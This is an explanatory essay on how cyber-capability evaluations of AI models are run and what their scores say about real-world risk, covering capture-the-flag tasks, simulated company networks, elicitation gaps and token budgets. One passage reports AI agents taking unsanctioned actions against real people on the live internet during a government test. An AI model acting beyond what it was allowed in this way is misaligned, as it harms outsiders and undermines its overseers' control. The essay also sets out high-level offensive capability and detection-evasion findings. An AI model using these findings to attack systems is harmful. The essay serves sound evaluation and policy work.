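# What cyber-capability evaluations show about the risk of an AI model

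## What cyber evaluations measure and what a risk is

A cyber evaluation is a test of how well an AI model performs tasks used in attacking or defending computer systems. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run these tests before a model's release. The results help developers decide what protections a model needs, such as filters, refusal training and limits on who may use it. Several developers have published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise to add protections or hold a model back.

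A cyber evaluation measures what a model can do in a prepared setting, whereas a risk concerns what happens to real people and organisations. Several steps separate the two, so a score alone does not show whether a model is safe or dangerous.

### Kinds of test

The simplest tests are written questions. A model might have to explain how a network protocol works or how a type of malicious software behaves, and it succeeds by answering correctly. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) consider such question sets useful for tracking a model during development but, on their own, a doubtful guide to whether it could do an attacker's job.

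A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained security puzzle. The testers hide an unguessable string of text, the "flag", in a small target system, and the model has to find a weakness that leads to it. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) built 50 such challenges at Google DeepMind with help from outside organisations. The model could run up to 30 commands per attempt, and it succeeded if the flag appeared anywhere in its commands, their output or its own text. This scoring is automatic and leaves little room for dispute, but the difficulty of CTFs varies widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level competition but solved none of the challenges in a professional one.

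A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an attack needs many linked steps. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company's network and has 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) estimates that human experts would take about 20 hours to complete them. Full success means reaching the end, but testers also give partial credit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and scores a model by how many it reaches on the way to stealing data from a protected database.

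Other tests use flaws in real software. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes one of them, BountyBench, as a set of 40 flaws from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report weaknesses. The model has to detect a flaw, repair it, or produce a working exploit, which uses the flaw to make the system do something it should forbid. A related test, HonestCyberEval, is much less lifelike because the testers plant the flaws and show the model the segments of code that contain them, which is help that real attackers don't get. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) defends this simplification because the test takes few resources to run and failure on it is still informative. A model that cannot exploit a flaw when shown the faulty code will probably not manage unaided either.

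Trials with human participants measure uplift, which is how much better a person or group can do something with access to AI than without it. In a simple trial, people attempt CTF tasks with and without an AI assistant, and uplift is the difference in how well they do. The choice of outcome matters a great deal. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes two biology trials that show this. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants worked in a laboratory, and access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed the work.

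Most of these tests, except for the ranges, examine one skill at a time. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested AI systems on web applications and networks resembling a company's, concludes that tests of isolated skills do not fully capture the point where finding a flaw becomes a realistic break-in.

### Hazard, frequency and consequence

Risk analysts usually break a risk into a hazard, a frequency and a consequence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives an example in which criminal groups with moderate resources attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The groups use AI to collect e-mail addresses, write the malicious code and compose convincing messages. The hazard is this misuse of AI, the frequency is how often such groups would attempt it, and the consequence is what the attacks would cost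 the firms. An analyst who has identified only the hazard does not yet know how often to expect such attacks.

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Cisco researchers Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) apply this scheme to cyber evaluations and argue that a capability score covers the hazard and only part of the frequency. Test designers identify a hazard when they choose a harmful use to test for. The score gives some idea of how reliably a model could do the work, which affects the frequency because attackers are likelier to adopt a reliable tool. The rest of the frequency depends on the attackers' circumstances, and the test does not measure the consequence.

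The score is unreliable even for the part it covers, because a test task is a stand-in for what attackers want. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's 2012 argument that scammers write implausible e-mails on purpose, so that only the most susceptible people reply. If he is right, studies of how convincingly AI can write a scam e-mail have measured the wrong skill.

On their account, four factors drive adoption. Criminals who want money will adopt whatever makes their existing operations cheaper, and the potential savings are large. A 2024 analysis by the evaluation organisation METR estimated that AI cost about a thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks that both could do. Scale attracts both criminals and states, because software can work on many victims at once. Accessibility matters most for opportunists with little skill, who will use a tool only if it is easy to use. Attackers also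 prefer tools that help them evade existing defences, or at least do not make detection more likely. AI-written phishing e-mail seemed to do well on all four factors, yet reported phishing did not jump after ChatGPT came out.

The damage also depends on what type of actor the capability appeals to, whether AI makes a new kind of attack feasible, and whether people who previously lacked the skill can now carry out attacks. A capability that appeals to a skilled group intent on serious harm matters more than one that appeals only to small-time fraudsters.

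Lukošiūtė and Swanda tried their framework on one use of AI, attackers asking a chat assistant for help with small technical jobs. They gave 100 neutrally worded requests to three leading models of the time. GPT-4 complied with 99% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 93% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 90%. Their answers were correct 52%, 55% and 33% of the time, respectively. Despite the high compliance, the researchers rated the risk as moderate. The help sped up learning and routine work but didn't allow dramatic savings or scale, enabled no new kind of attack, and was useful mainly to people who already knew the field.

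The researchers based that rating on their own judgement of each factor and gave no rule for combining the factors. All three models have long been superseded, so the rating is out of date, though the list of factors is less so. The researchers wrote at the time that they might worry more about a far more accurate open-weight model, whose parameters anyone could download and whose safeguards users could then remove.

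Rodriguez and colleagues reach a similar view by looking at what an attack requires. Some stages of an attack are slow, expensive or beyond the attacker's skill, and AI makes the most difference when it makes one of those stages faster, cheaper or easier. A high score on a stage that attackers already find easy indicates little added risk. CSIS makes the same point about attackers, who start with very different amounts of money, expertise and access. A model might not help a novice enough to carry out a serious attack, but it could still give a well-equipped group the one thing it lacked.

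### From a score to harm

A high score leads to damage only if the score reflects what the model can do, someone with access uses the model for an attack, the attack succeeds against a defended target, and the successful attack causes harm. Risk modellers quantify each step and combine the numbers into an estimate of expected damage.

Bengio and colleagues point out that a model may score above its underlying capability because its training data included the test, or below it because the testers failed to bring out its best performance. Outsiders reportedly used scaffolds, software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, to get stronger cyber performance from some models than testers had found before release. The difference between what testers get out of a model and what a determined user could get is called the elicitation gap. Because of this gap, Jackson and colleagues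 treat scores as lower bounds on ability. That is sound with respect to elicitation, but a model may still perform worse in the field than it did in the test. For instance, results from tests in which the model can read a program's source code do not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see.

Users' access to a model's capabilities depends on its safeguards, which testers often remove. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute disables some safety filters to find the most a model can do, so its scores may describe a model that ordinary users cannot get. But safeguards don't block every harmful request. Three models accepted nearly all of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's neutral requests, but only 8% to 34% of the openly criminal requests in an existing test set. Much of an attacker's work looks like ordinary system administration, so a filter strict enough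 to stop it would also hinder administrators.

When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones, the range had no active defenders, meaning people or systems that watch a network and respond to attacks as they happen. The test also did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

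Even successful attacks vary in how much damage they do. A firm with good backups may recover from a break-in within days, while a hospital without them may have to turn patients away. Jackson and colleagues write that the same capability can pose a manageable risk in one context and an intolerable one in another, depending on the protections in place and who the attackers are.

All of this assumes that a person decides to attack somebody. A model may also cause harm without being asked to, which depends on its propensity, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm. It had left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters, so the rate cannot be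 applied to ordinary use. Adoption factors, such as whether criminals find a tool cheap or convenient, don't help predict these actions, because they happened without a criminal choosing to use the model.

Defenders use the same abilities as attackers. A model that finds software flaws quickly helps whoever finds a flaw first, which may be the company that can fix it. CSIS reports that in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. Risk could therefore fall even as models score higher on finding flaws. However, Bengio and colleagues note that attackers have one advantage, because an organisation that protects critical systems needs assurance that a tool is reliable before adopting it, and a criminal does not.

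### False reassurance and false alarm

An evaluator can give false reassurance by calling a model safe because of a weak result when the model could do serious damage, or raise a false alarm by calling a model dangerous because of a strong result when little harm would follow. Fixed cut-offs can lead to both errors. Jackson and colleagues criticise company thresholds for treating every model above a line as risky and every model below it as safe, without giving probabilities.

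Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. In cybersecurity, a false alarm does further harm because broad restrictions on a model also keep it from defenders.

How much a result shows about a model's ability depends on how hard the test was. If a model fails an easy, simplified task, that is decent evidence of weakness, provided the testers made a serious effort to get it to succeed. A model that fails a very hard task may well still be able to do easier things that are dangerous. Success on an easy task is little evidence that a model is dangerous, but success on a realistic network with people defending it would be strong evidence.

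There is good reason to act on scores despite these gaps, because testers can repeat the same test on every new model before release. Evidence of harm arrives late and is hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues observe that people can rarely conclude with confidence from incident reports that AI was responsible, and that a rise in recorded attacks may only reflect better detection. By the time such data showed whether a model was causing harm, attackers might have had it for months, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. OpenAI acted on pre-release evidence in 2026, when it said after preliminary evaluations of its forthcoming model Astra that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the higher of the two levels in its framework.

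Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider a version of this reply, in which broad testing serves as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become threats. They concede that their own framework has probably missed crucial factors, but argue that researchers have limited time and need some way to choose which capabilities to study and defend against. This does not really answer the objection, since an early warning can be useful without being an estimate of risk, as long as it prompts somebody to examine access, defences and likely damage. Lukošiūtė and Swanda ask anyone who publishes a capability evaluation either to carry out a proper risk assessment or to state explicitly that the findings concern technical ability only.

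## Simulated networks: from The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI built its cyber ranges because a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines and can take experts hours, days or weeks. It also wanted tests that run by themselves, because it often gets only a short time with a new model before release, as Mahmoud Ghanem of AISI explained in a 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. With a range, testers can give a model a goal, leave it to work for hours, and then give the next model the same problem. AISI credits the security firm SpecterOps with designing and building the early ranges, in a tribute in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

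### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates the network of a small company with weak defences. Its 32 steps would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to explore it and eventually take full control. The designers planted a route through the network, so the test is whether the model can find and complete an attack that is known to be possible.

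No publicly released model had managed this before April 2026, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then did it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI found that it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI expected a larger token budget to raise these scores.

AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved it in 3 of 10. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview is weak evidence of improvement, because with only ten attempts each, two equally able models would differ by at least this much by chance in more than a third of such comparisons.

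Better evidence came from a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, the equipment that runs machinery in a plant. The April version of Mythos Preview could not complete it. AISI warned at the time against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the office-computing part of the range and never properly reached the rest. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. As the April failure shows, when a model fails at an early step of a long test, testers learn nothing about how it would have handled the later ones.

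The two versions also showed that a result applies only to the version tested. AISI said that a later iteration of the same model can perform much better, without a new release to prompt more testing.

By then the institute's other tests were close to saturation. Its set of shorter tasks includes six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even though AISI had kept the token budget low to keep scores comparable over the years. AISI had also predicted in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the strongest models. It began building harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cybersecurity.

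### Zero Energy

The hardest of the new ranges, Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps built it with AISI, and the NCSC reviewed its design, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The builders followed many standard defensive practices, including threat modelling (working out in advance how attackers might get in and designing against it) and expert review of the design's security. The work took five months.

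The builders of Zero Energy also planted no route through the network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and use a way through such a network on its own. In The Last Ones, a model has to find a weakness that the designers put there, which is likely to be of a familiar kind, whereas in Zero Energy it has to find one that the designers and their reviewers missed. This makes success more impressive, but if every model had failed, the result would have been hard to interpret, because there might have been no way through.

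That problem did not arise when AISI tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy. AISI announced the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed in every run. No human helped any of the models.

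Twelve successes in a row are fairly strong evidence of reliability. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a one in twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this network is probably higher than 78%.

The runs were also cheap. According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage per solution, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. Most headlines gave 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, which was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months people spent on the range, but Thesis9 points out that those months went into building the range, not solving it. AISI estimated the human working time for The Last Ones, but the published coverage of Zero Energy has no equivalent, so these results don't show how much cheaper the model is than a skilled human team.

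GPT-6 Astra's times suggest that limited time may have contributed to GPT-5.6 Sol's failure. If AISI had stopped every run at 40 hours, at least six of GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes would have counted as failures. AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

AISI was most struck by how the two Astra models got in. Both carried out what it called "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. Earlier models had mostly applied known methods, and AISI had not seen such research in its ranges before.

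Part of the jump from no successes to only successes, between models released months apart, may come from the way small gains on each step compound over a long test. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model must get every one right. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will finish about 19% of its runs, and one that succeeds 99% of the time will finish about 72%. This calculation is crude, because real agents can go back and try again after a mistake.

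*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, reports results that fit this explanation. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol scored much closer together on its short, single-skill challenges than on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting software flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and 85%. Still, compounding cannot explain everything AISI saw. If the Astra models really did start doing a kind of research that earlier models did not attempt, they gained more than a lower error rate. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but says it cannot quantify the difference.

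### Which way the limits bias the result

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the pass rates overstate what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. The overstatement is smaller for approved security professionals, because OpenAI offers them a version that refuses less, although it still monitors them.

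Safeguards hardly matter for open-weight models. None has been reported to solve Zero Energy, but they are not far behind closed models. On 70 short tasks, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the strongest closed models released four months earlier. AISI estimates the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Testing a model without its safeguards may therefore be a poor guide to what the public can do today but a reasonable guide to what it will be able to do next year.

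A setup error also raised the result. AISI misconfigured the range, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. They had no login details, but they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. This undermines any claim that the models can break into such a company from outside. It affects the comparison with The Last Ones and Cooling Tower much less, because the model also starts with network access in both of those. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

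Internet access was off throughout, which probably made the task harder. A real attacker can look up documentation, download tools and read about recently discovered flaws. AISI had good reason to keep access off. It used to give agents internet access to mirror an attacker's tools, until some agents acted against real people during the exercise it reported in August. AISI then paused its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened internet controls and added live monitoring before resuming most of its evaluations around the start of October.

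The effect of the network's size is harder to judge. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2026) used a university network of about 8,000 machines. A large network takes longer to explore, and an attacker can get lost in it. The AI systems in *AgentCyberRange*, tested some months before the Astra models, tended to overlook parts of the target that were not in plain view. But every extra machine, service and employee also gives an attacker another possible way in.

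Cloud systems are a good example of this. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of the institute's own research platform, and found several real ones. One was a previously unknown fault in the cloud environment that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. The staff were working with the models on their own system, so the exercise doesn't show that a model would have found the fault alone. But it suggests that adding cloud services to Zero Energy would have given the models more to exploit as well as more to search.

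The word "hardened" also covers networks that vary widely in security. A test network is easier to attack if its builders disabled some protections or left software on older patches, and such shortcuts inflate the score. These differences matter when comparing findings from AISI and Irregular that seem to conflict. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. One criterion for that rating is the ability to devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but observed no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. Both findings can be correct if Zero Energy, which followed many standard practices, was less secure than Irregular's toughest targets.

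Success on the range is also narrower than success in a real attack. The model only has to compromise the network once, whereas a spy may need to keep access for months, and an extortionist has to do enough damage, or steal enough data, to make the victim pay. A run that AISI counts as a complete success might be worth little to either of them. A model that can compromise the network, which is the harder part, may well be able to do the rest, but AISI did not test this.

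AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" and believes the models' abilities probably go further than it has shown. The lack of internet access is one reason to agree. The models solved the range in every completed run, so the range cannot measure how much harder a network would have to be before they started to fail.

The result is a lower bound on what the models can do in that environment, with those starting conditions. The 12 out of 12 should not be read as a minimum success rate for attacks on real companies, because the head start and the lack of defenders made the range easier than many real targets.

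### What a test without active defenders leaves open

Zero Energy had automated security controls, so the Astra models did get past some defences, but it had no active defenders. The lack of defenders separates the test from a real attack more than any other limit does, because staff who notice an intruder can respond during the attack. They can cut off a machine, cancel a stolen password or shut down the service that the intruder was about to use.

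A modest success rate is also more worrying for an organisation that nobody is guarding. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones. If attempts are independent and a failure doesn't prevent further attempts, an attacker with that success rate has a 97% chance of getting through at least once in ten tries. This is roughly the situation on an unwatched network, where a failed attempt wastes only some computing time. If a security team is watching, the first failure may alert them, and they then remove the attacker's foothold and fix the weakness before the attacker can try again.

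The test does not show whether the models can avoid detection. Alarms have no consequences on an undefended range, so a model that sets them off there might still be quiet when stealth mattered. Quiet behaviour on the range would prove little either, because no defender is trying to detect it.

Other evidence suggests that models' stealth lags behind their other cyber capabilities. Irregular scores evasion separately and gave GPT-6 Astra 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though one of them solved Zero Energy in every run it finished and the other never solved it. *AgentCyberRange* also found that systems left warning signs when they faced defences, and that their results varied considerably between runs. These findings are somewhat reassuring for an organisation with a competent security team, but an evasion score of about 50% is not low if the attacker has many targets to choose from.

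The median run took 15.4 hours, which gives a team that works around the clock plenty of time to notice something. But if a company's staff check alerts only in office hours, an attack of that length that began on Friday evening would be over by Saturday morning, before staff checked the alerts. Knowing that a company has defenders is therefore a poor guide to how much difference they would make, and a range that included defenders would have to specify how quickly they respond and how much they see.

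AISI said in April that it would build ranges with live monitoring and incident response, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends that evaluations include active defenders. Human defenders are expensive, though, and they get tired and learn the range after a few runs, which spoils the comparison between models. Testers could use AI defenders instead, but then a model's score would depend partly on how good the defending model was.

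### The NCSC's response

The NCSC published its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the day of AISI's announcement. Its author, Peter Haigh, wrote that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The security company fromIT reports in *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* that the NCSC considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. The NCSC wants organisations to carry out its existing advice sooner, and recommended no new protective measures.

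The evidence supports the claim about old risk analyses. In 2025 no publicly released model could complete even The Last Ones, so a company could sensibly assume that an attack on its whole network would need skilled people. The April result showed that this assumption no longer holds for companies with weak defences, and the Zero Energy result showed the same for companies that had followed good practice.

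Zero Energy does not show how much a company's assessment of its risk should change, because it provides no figures on how many criminals can get such a model without safeguards, how many of them would prefer it to their current methods, or how much damage they would do. A company could redo its analysis, as the NCSC asks, and reasonably conclude that its risk has risen only a little so far. "Demands a response" is sound advice if it means that organisations should redo their analysis, but the test does not support the stronger reading that every organisation is already in much greater danger.

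The main reason to hurry is the prospect of more capable open-weight models. If they remain four to seven months behind, one with GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities would appear between about March and June 2027. This projection is rough because AISI measured the lag on easier tests than Zero Energy, and the lag may be longer for the most demanding work. But many organisations need more than seven months to replace old systems or set up proper monitoring, so those that wait for a wave of attacks before starting will be late.

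AISI's forecasting record is another reason to act quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time and was surprised by the speed of progress, according to the AFP report in Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute says it has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no sign of a slowdown. Because it has repeatedly underestimated progress, AISI and the people who rely on its forecasts have reason to expect that it will do so again.

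The NCSC advises organisations to do familiar things faster, such as installing updates, restricting access and keeping good logs. But Zero Energy's builders followed many standard defensive practices, and the Astra models still got through. The result is hardly evidence that those practices keep such a model out.

These results suggest that basic defences hold off weaker models. GPT-5.5 solved the poorly defended Last Ones in some attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, made no progress on Zero Energy. The comparison is imperfect because Zero Energy has stronger defences and also lacks a planted route. Even so, most attackers will not have the best model without its safeguards, so a network that can stop last summer's models will still stop many attackers. Basic defences also help against people who use no AI, so the advice would be right even if AISI had badly misjudged the danger.

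The security measure that Zero Energy most obviously lacked was a team watching the network. Irregular's evasion scores give some support to the idea that organisations should prioritise monitoring when they next spend money on security. But AISI has not yet tested the same models on the same network with people monitoring it, which would show how much monitoring helps.

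## Low scores that rose when the test was run differently

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because of how the testers ran the test. The second may be why GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy. Nobody knows the best a model could do, so the full elicitation gap, the difference between that best and the model's test score, can't be measured. But researchers have several times retested the same model with more effort to bring out its best performance, and the rise in score is the minimum amount by which the first test underestimated the model's ability.

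### Large gains from cheap changes

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, which tested, among other things, whether models could find and trigger memory errors in small programs. The models did badly, and Meta concluded they were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the tests were unrealistically hard because a model had to answer immediately, without reasoning or checking its work. Their system, Project Naptime, let models work more like a human researcher. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 to 1.00, the maximum, on one set of tests and from 0.16 to 0.76 on another.

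Extra attempts explain only a small part of the rise. GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.20 on the first set when Glazunov and Brand gave it 20 attempts under Meta's original conditions, but it scored 0.71 on a single attempt with Naptime.

Weaker models seemed to gain much less from Naptime. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 with it after 20 attempts, compared with 0.19 without it. But when the researchers added one sentence that stated the task more clearly, another small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, went from 0.26 to 0.72, and they expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve in a similar way. So even after a serious effort at elicitation, some of the remaining failures came from unclear instructions rather than a lack of ability.

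The higher scores had problems too. Some tests in the second set had an unintended easy solution, and GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55 when Glazunov and Brand removed it. They also warned that a puzzle that always contains a flaw is very different from real security research, where much of the work is deciding where to look.

A year later, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested how much an attacker could improve a model on a very small budget. The Princeton-led team started with an open-weight model that had a success rate of 0.58 on 36 tasks from a high-school hacking competition. With eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, costing under $36, they raised that rate by more than 40%, to above 0.8, without a stronger model or outside expertise. Hacking suits this kind of self-improvement because an attacker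 can usually tell immediately whether an attempt has worked.

The headline gain compares the score from one attempt at the start with the score from several attempts afterwards. That comparison is fair when an attacker can retry freely, such as on a copy of a program on their own machine. It is less fair for a live system that locks accounts or blocks an intruder after a few failures, and Wei and colleagues found smaller gains in that setting.

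Other testers have invited outsiders to do better. In March 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, ran a competition of 20 challenges for AI and human teams, with a total prize pool of $7,500. It chose the difficulty so that its own agent would solve about half. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that four of the seven AI agents solved 19. Palisade's own agent solved 14, so the challenges were easier than intended and the gap was smaller than the target of half suggests. Teams also designed their own agents, so some of the remaining difference may come from the underlying models.

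One team spent about 500 hours developing its agent and another spent 17, and both agents solved 19 challenges. In a second competition a week later, the 500-hour agent solved 20 of the 62 challenges, while a Palisade agent that had also solved 19 in the first competition solved only 5. Petrov and Volkov blame their software, which was not built to interact with outside machines, as about two-thirds of the challenges required. That can't be the whole explanation, since the agent also failed most of the challenges that didn't require this, but anyone who saw only its second score would have badly underrated it.

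They also cite a case in which the model stayed the same. GPT-4o had solved up to 40% of one set of challenges in earlier work, and another team got it to solve 92% after five weeks of effort.

Better scaffolds may matter less than they used to. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised the leading models' success rate on a public software engineering test by almost 40%. That advantage had shrunk by the time of the report, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful or the test had become too easy to show the difference. By then, test scores had started to depend more on how much text the testers let a model read and write.

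### What a larger token budget buys

Evaluators cap the token budget to keep tests affordable and comparable. The cap used to have little effect on scores, because older models lost track of long tasks and mostly didn't benefit from extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with results from Irregular, found that models released around November 2025 made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let them solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks.

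Runs at the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The expense for an evaluator comes from repeating them across many tasks, which an attacker with one target doesn't need to do. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a difference that could put it over a capability threshold.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that all ten models tested on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so even that cap was too low to find their limits.

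Larger token budgets also improved results on longer attacks. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on its company-network and industrial ranges. Progress rose with the logarithm of the computing used, and AISI saw no plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Someone without special skill could get this gain by paying for a longer run and waiting for it to finish.

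A logarithmic relationship means that each tenfold increase in spending adds roughly the same amount of progress. It can be written as

steps completed ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens),

where b is the number of steps gained per tenfold increase. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones at 10 million tokens and about 16 at 100 million, so b was about 6. If the line continued, the model would need around 40 billion tokens to average all 32 steps, at a cost of roughly $30,000 at its 2026 price. That is a crude extrapolation, since later steps may be harder and some may be beyond the model altogether. It does show that a logarithmic curve gets expensive quickly, though not necessarily too expensive for a criminal group that expects a large ransom.

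Better models raised scores far more than extra tokens did. With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 eighteen months later. Two months after that, Mythos Preview finished the range in some attempts without using billions of tokens.

Even a better model needs a large enough token budget to show what it can do. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026). An evaluator who had capped the test at 10 million would have wrongly reported that Mythos Preview could not complete an attack on a small company's network.

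Extra computing did not help on a set of medical questions, where every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, so a low cap on computing is especially likely to reduce scores in cyber evaluations.

### Time horizons and doubling times

AISI uses a method from METR to summarise progress on its shorter cyber tasks as a time horizon. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to do it, not the time the model takes. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. AISI estimated this at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which means that the model would probably complete four out of five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, as long as they resembled those in the test.

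For these estimates, AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep scores comparable over the years. Without the cap, the newest models also succeed too often for AISI to calculate a reliable horizon.

The 2.5-million-token cap understates ability, especially on the longest tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a human would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Under the cap, a model gets a full attempt at the short tasks but may run out of tokens partway through the long ones, which determine whether its time horizon is high. GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of the longest tasks under the cap but solved it every time without the cap.

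Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The strongest models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, a sevenfold increase that would take about 13 months of new models at the rate of progress AISI estimated in February 2026. The 14-hour figure is uncertain, because the longest task in the set in May was 12 hours. Unless AISI had since added longer tasks, the figure is an extrapolation.

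AISI originally estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, and described that figure as an upper bound on the doubling time. Its later estimate, for the period since late 2024, was 4.7 months. In a year, the horizon would become 2.8 times as long at the first rate and nearly six times as long at the second. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which exceeded both trends, were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

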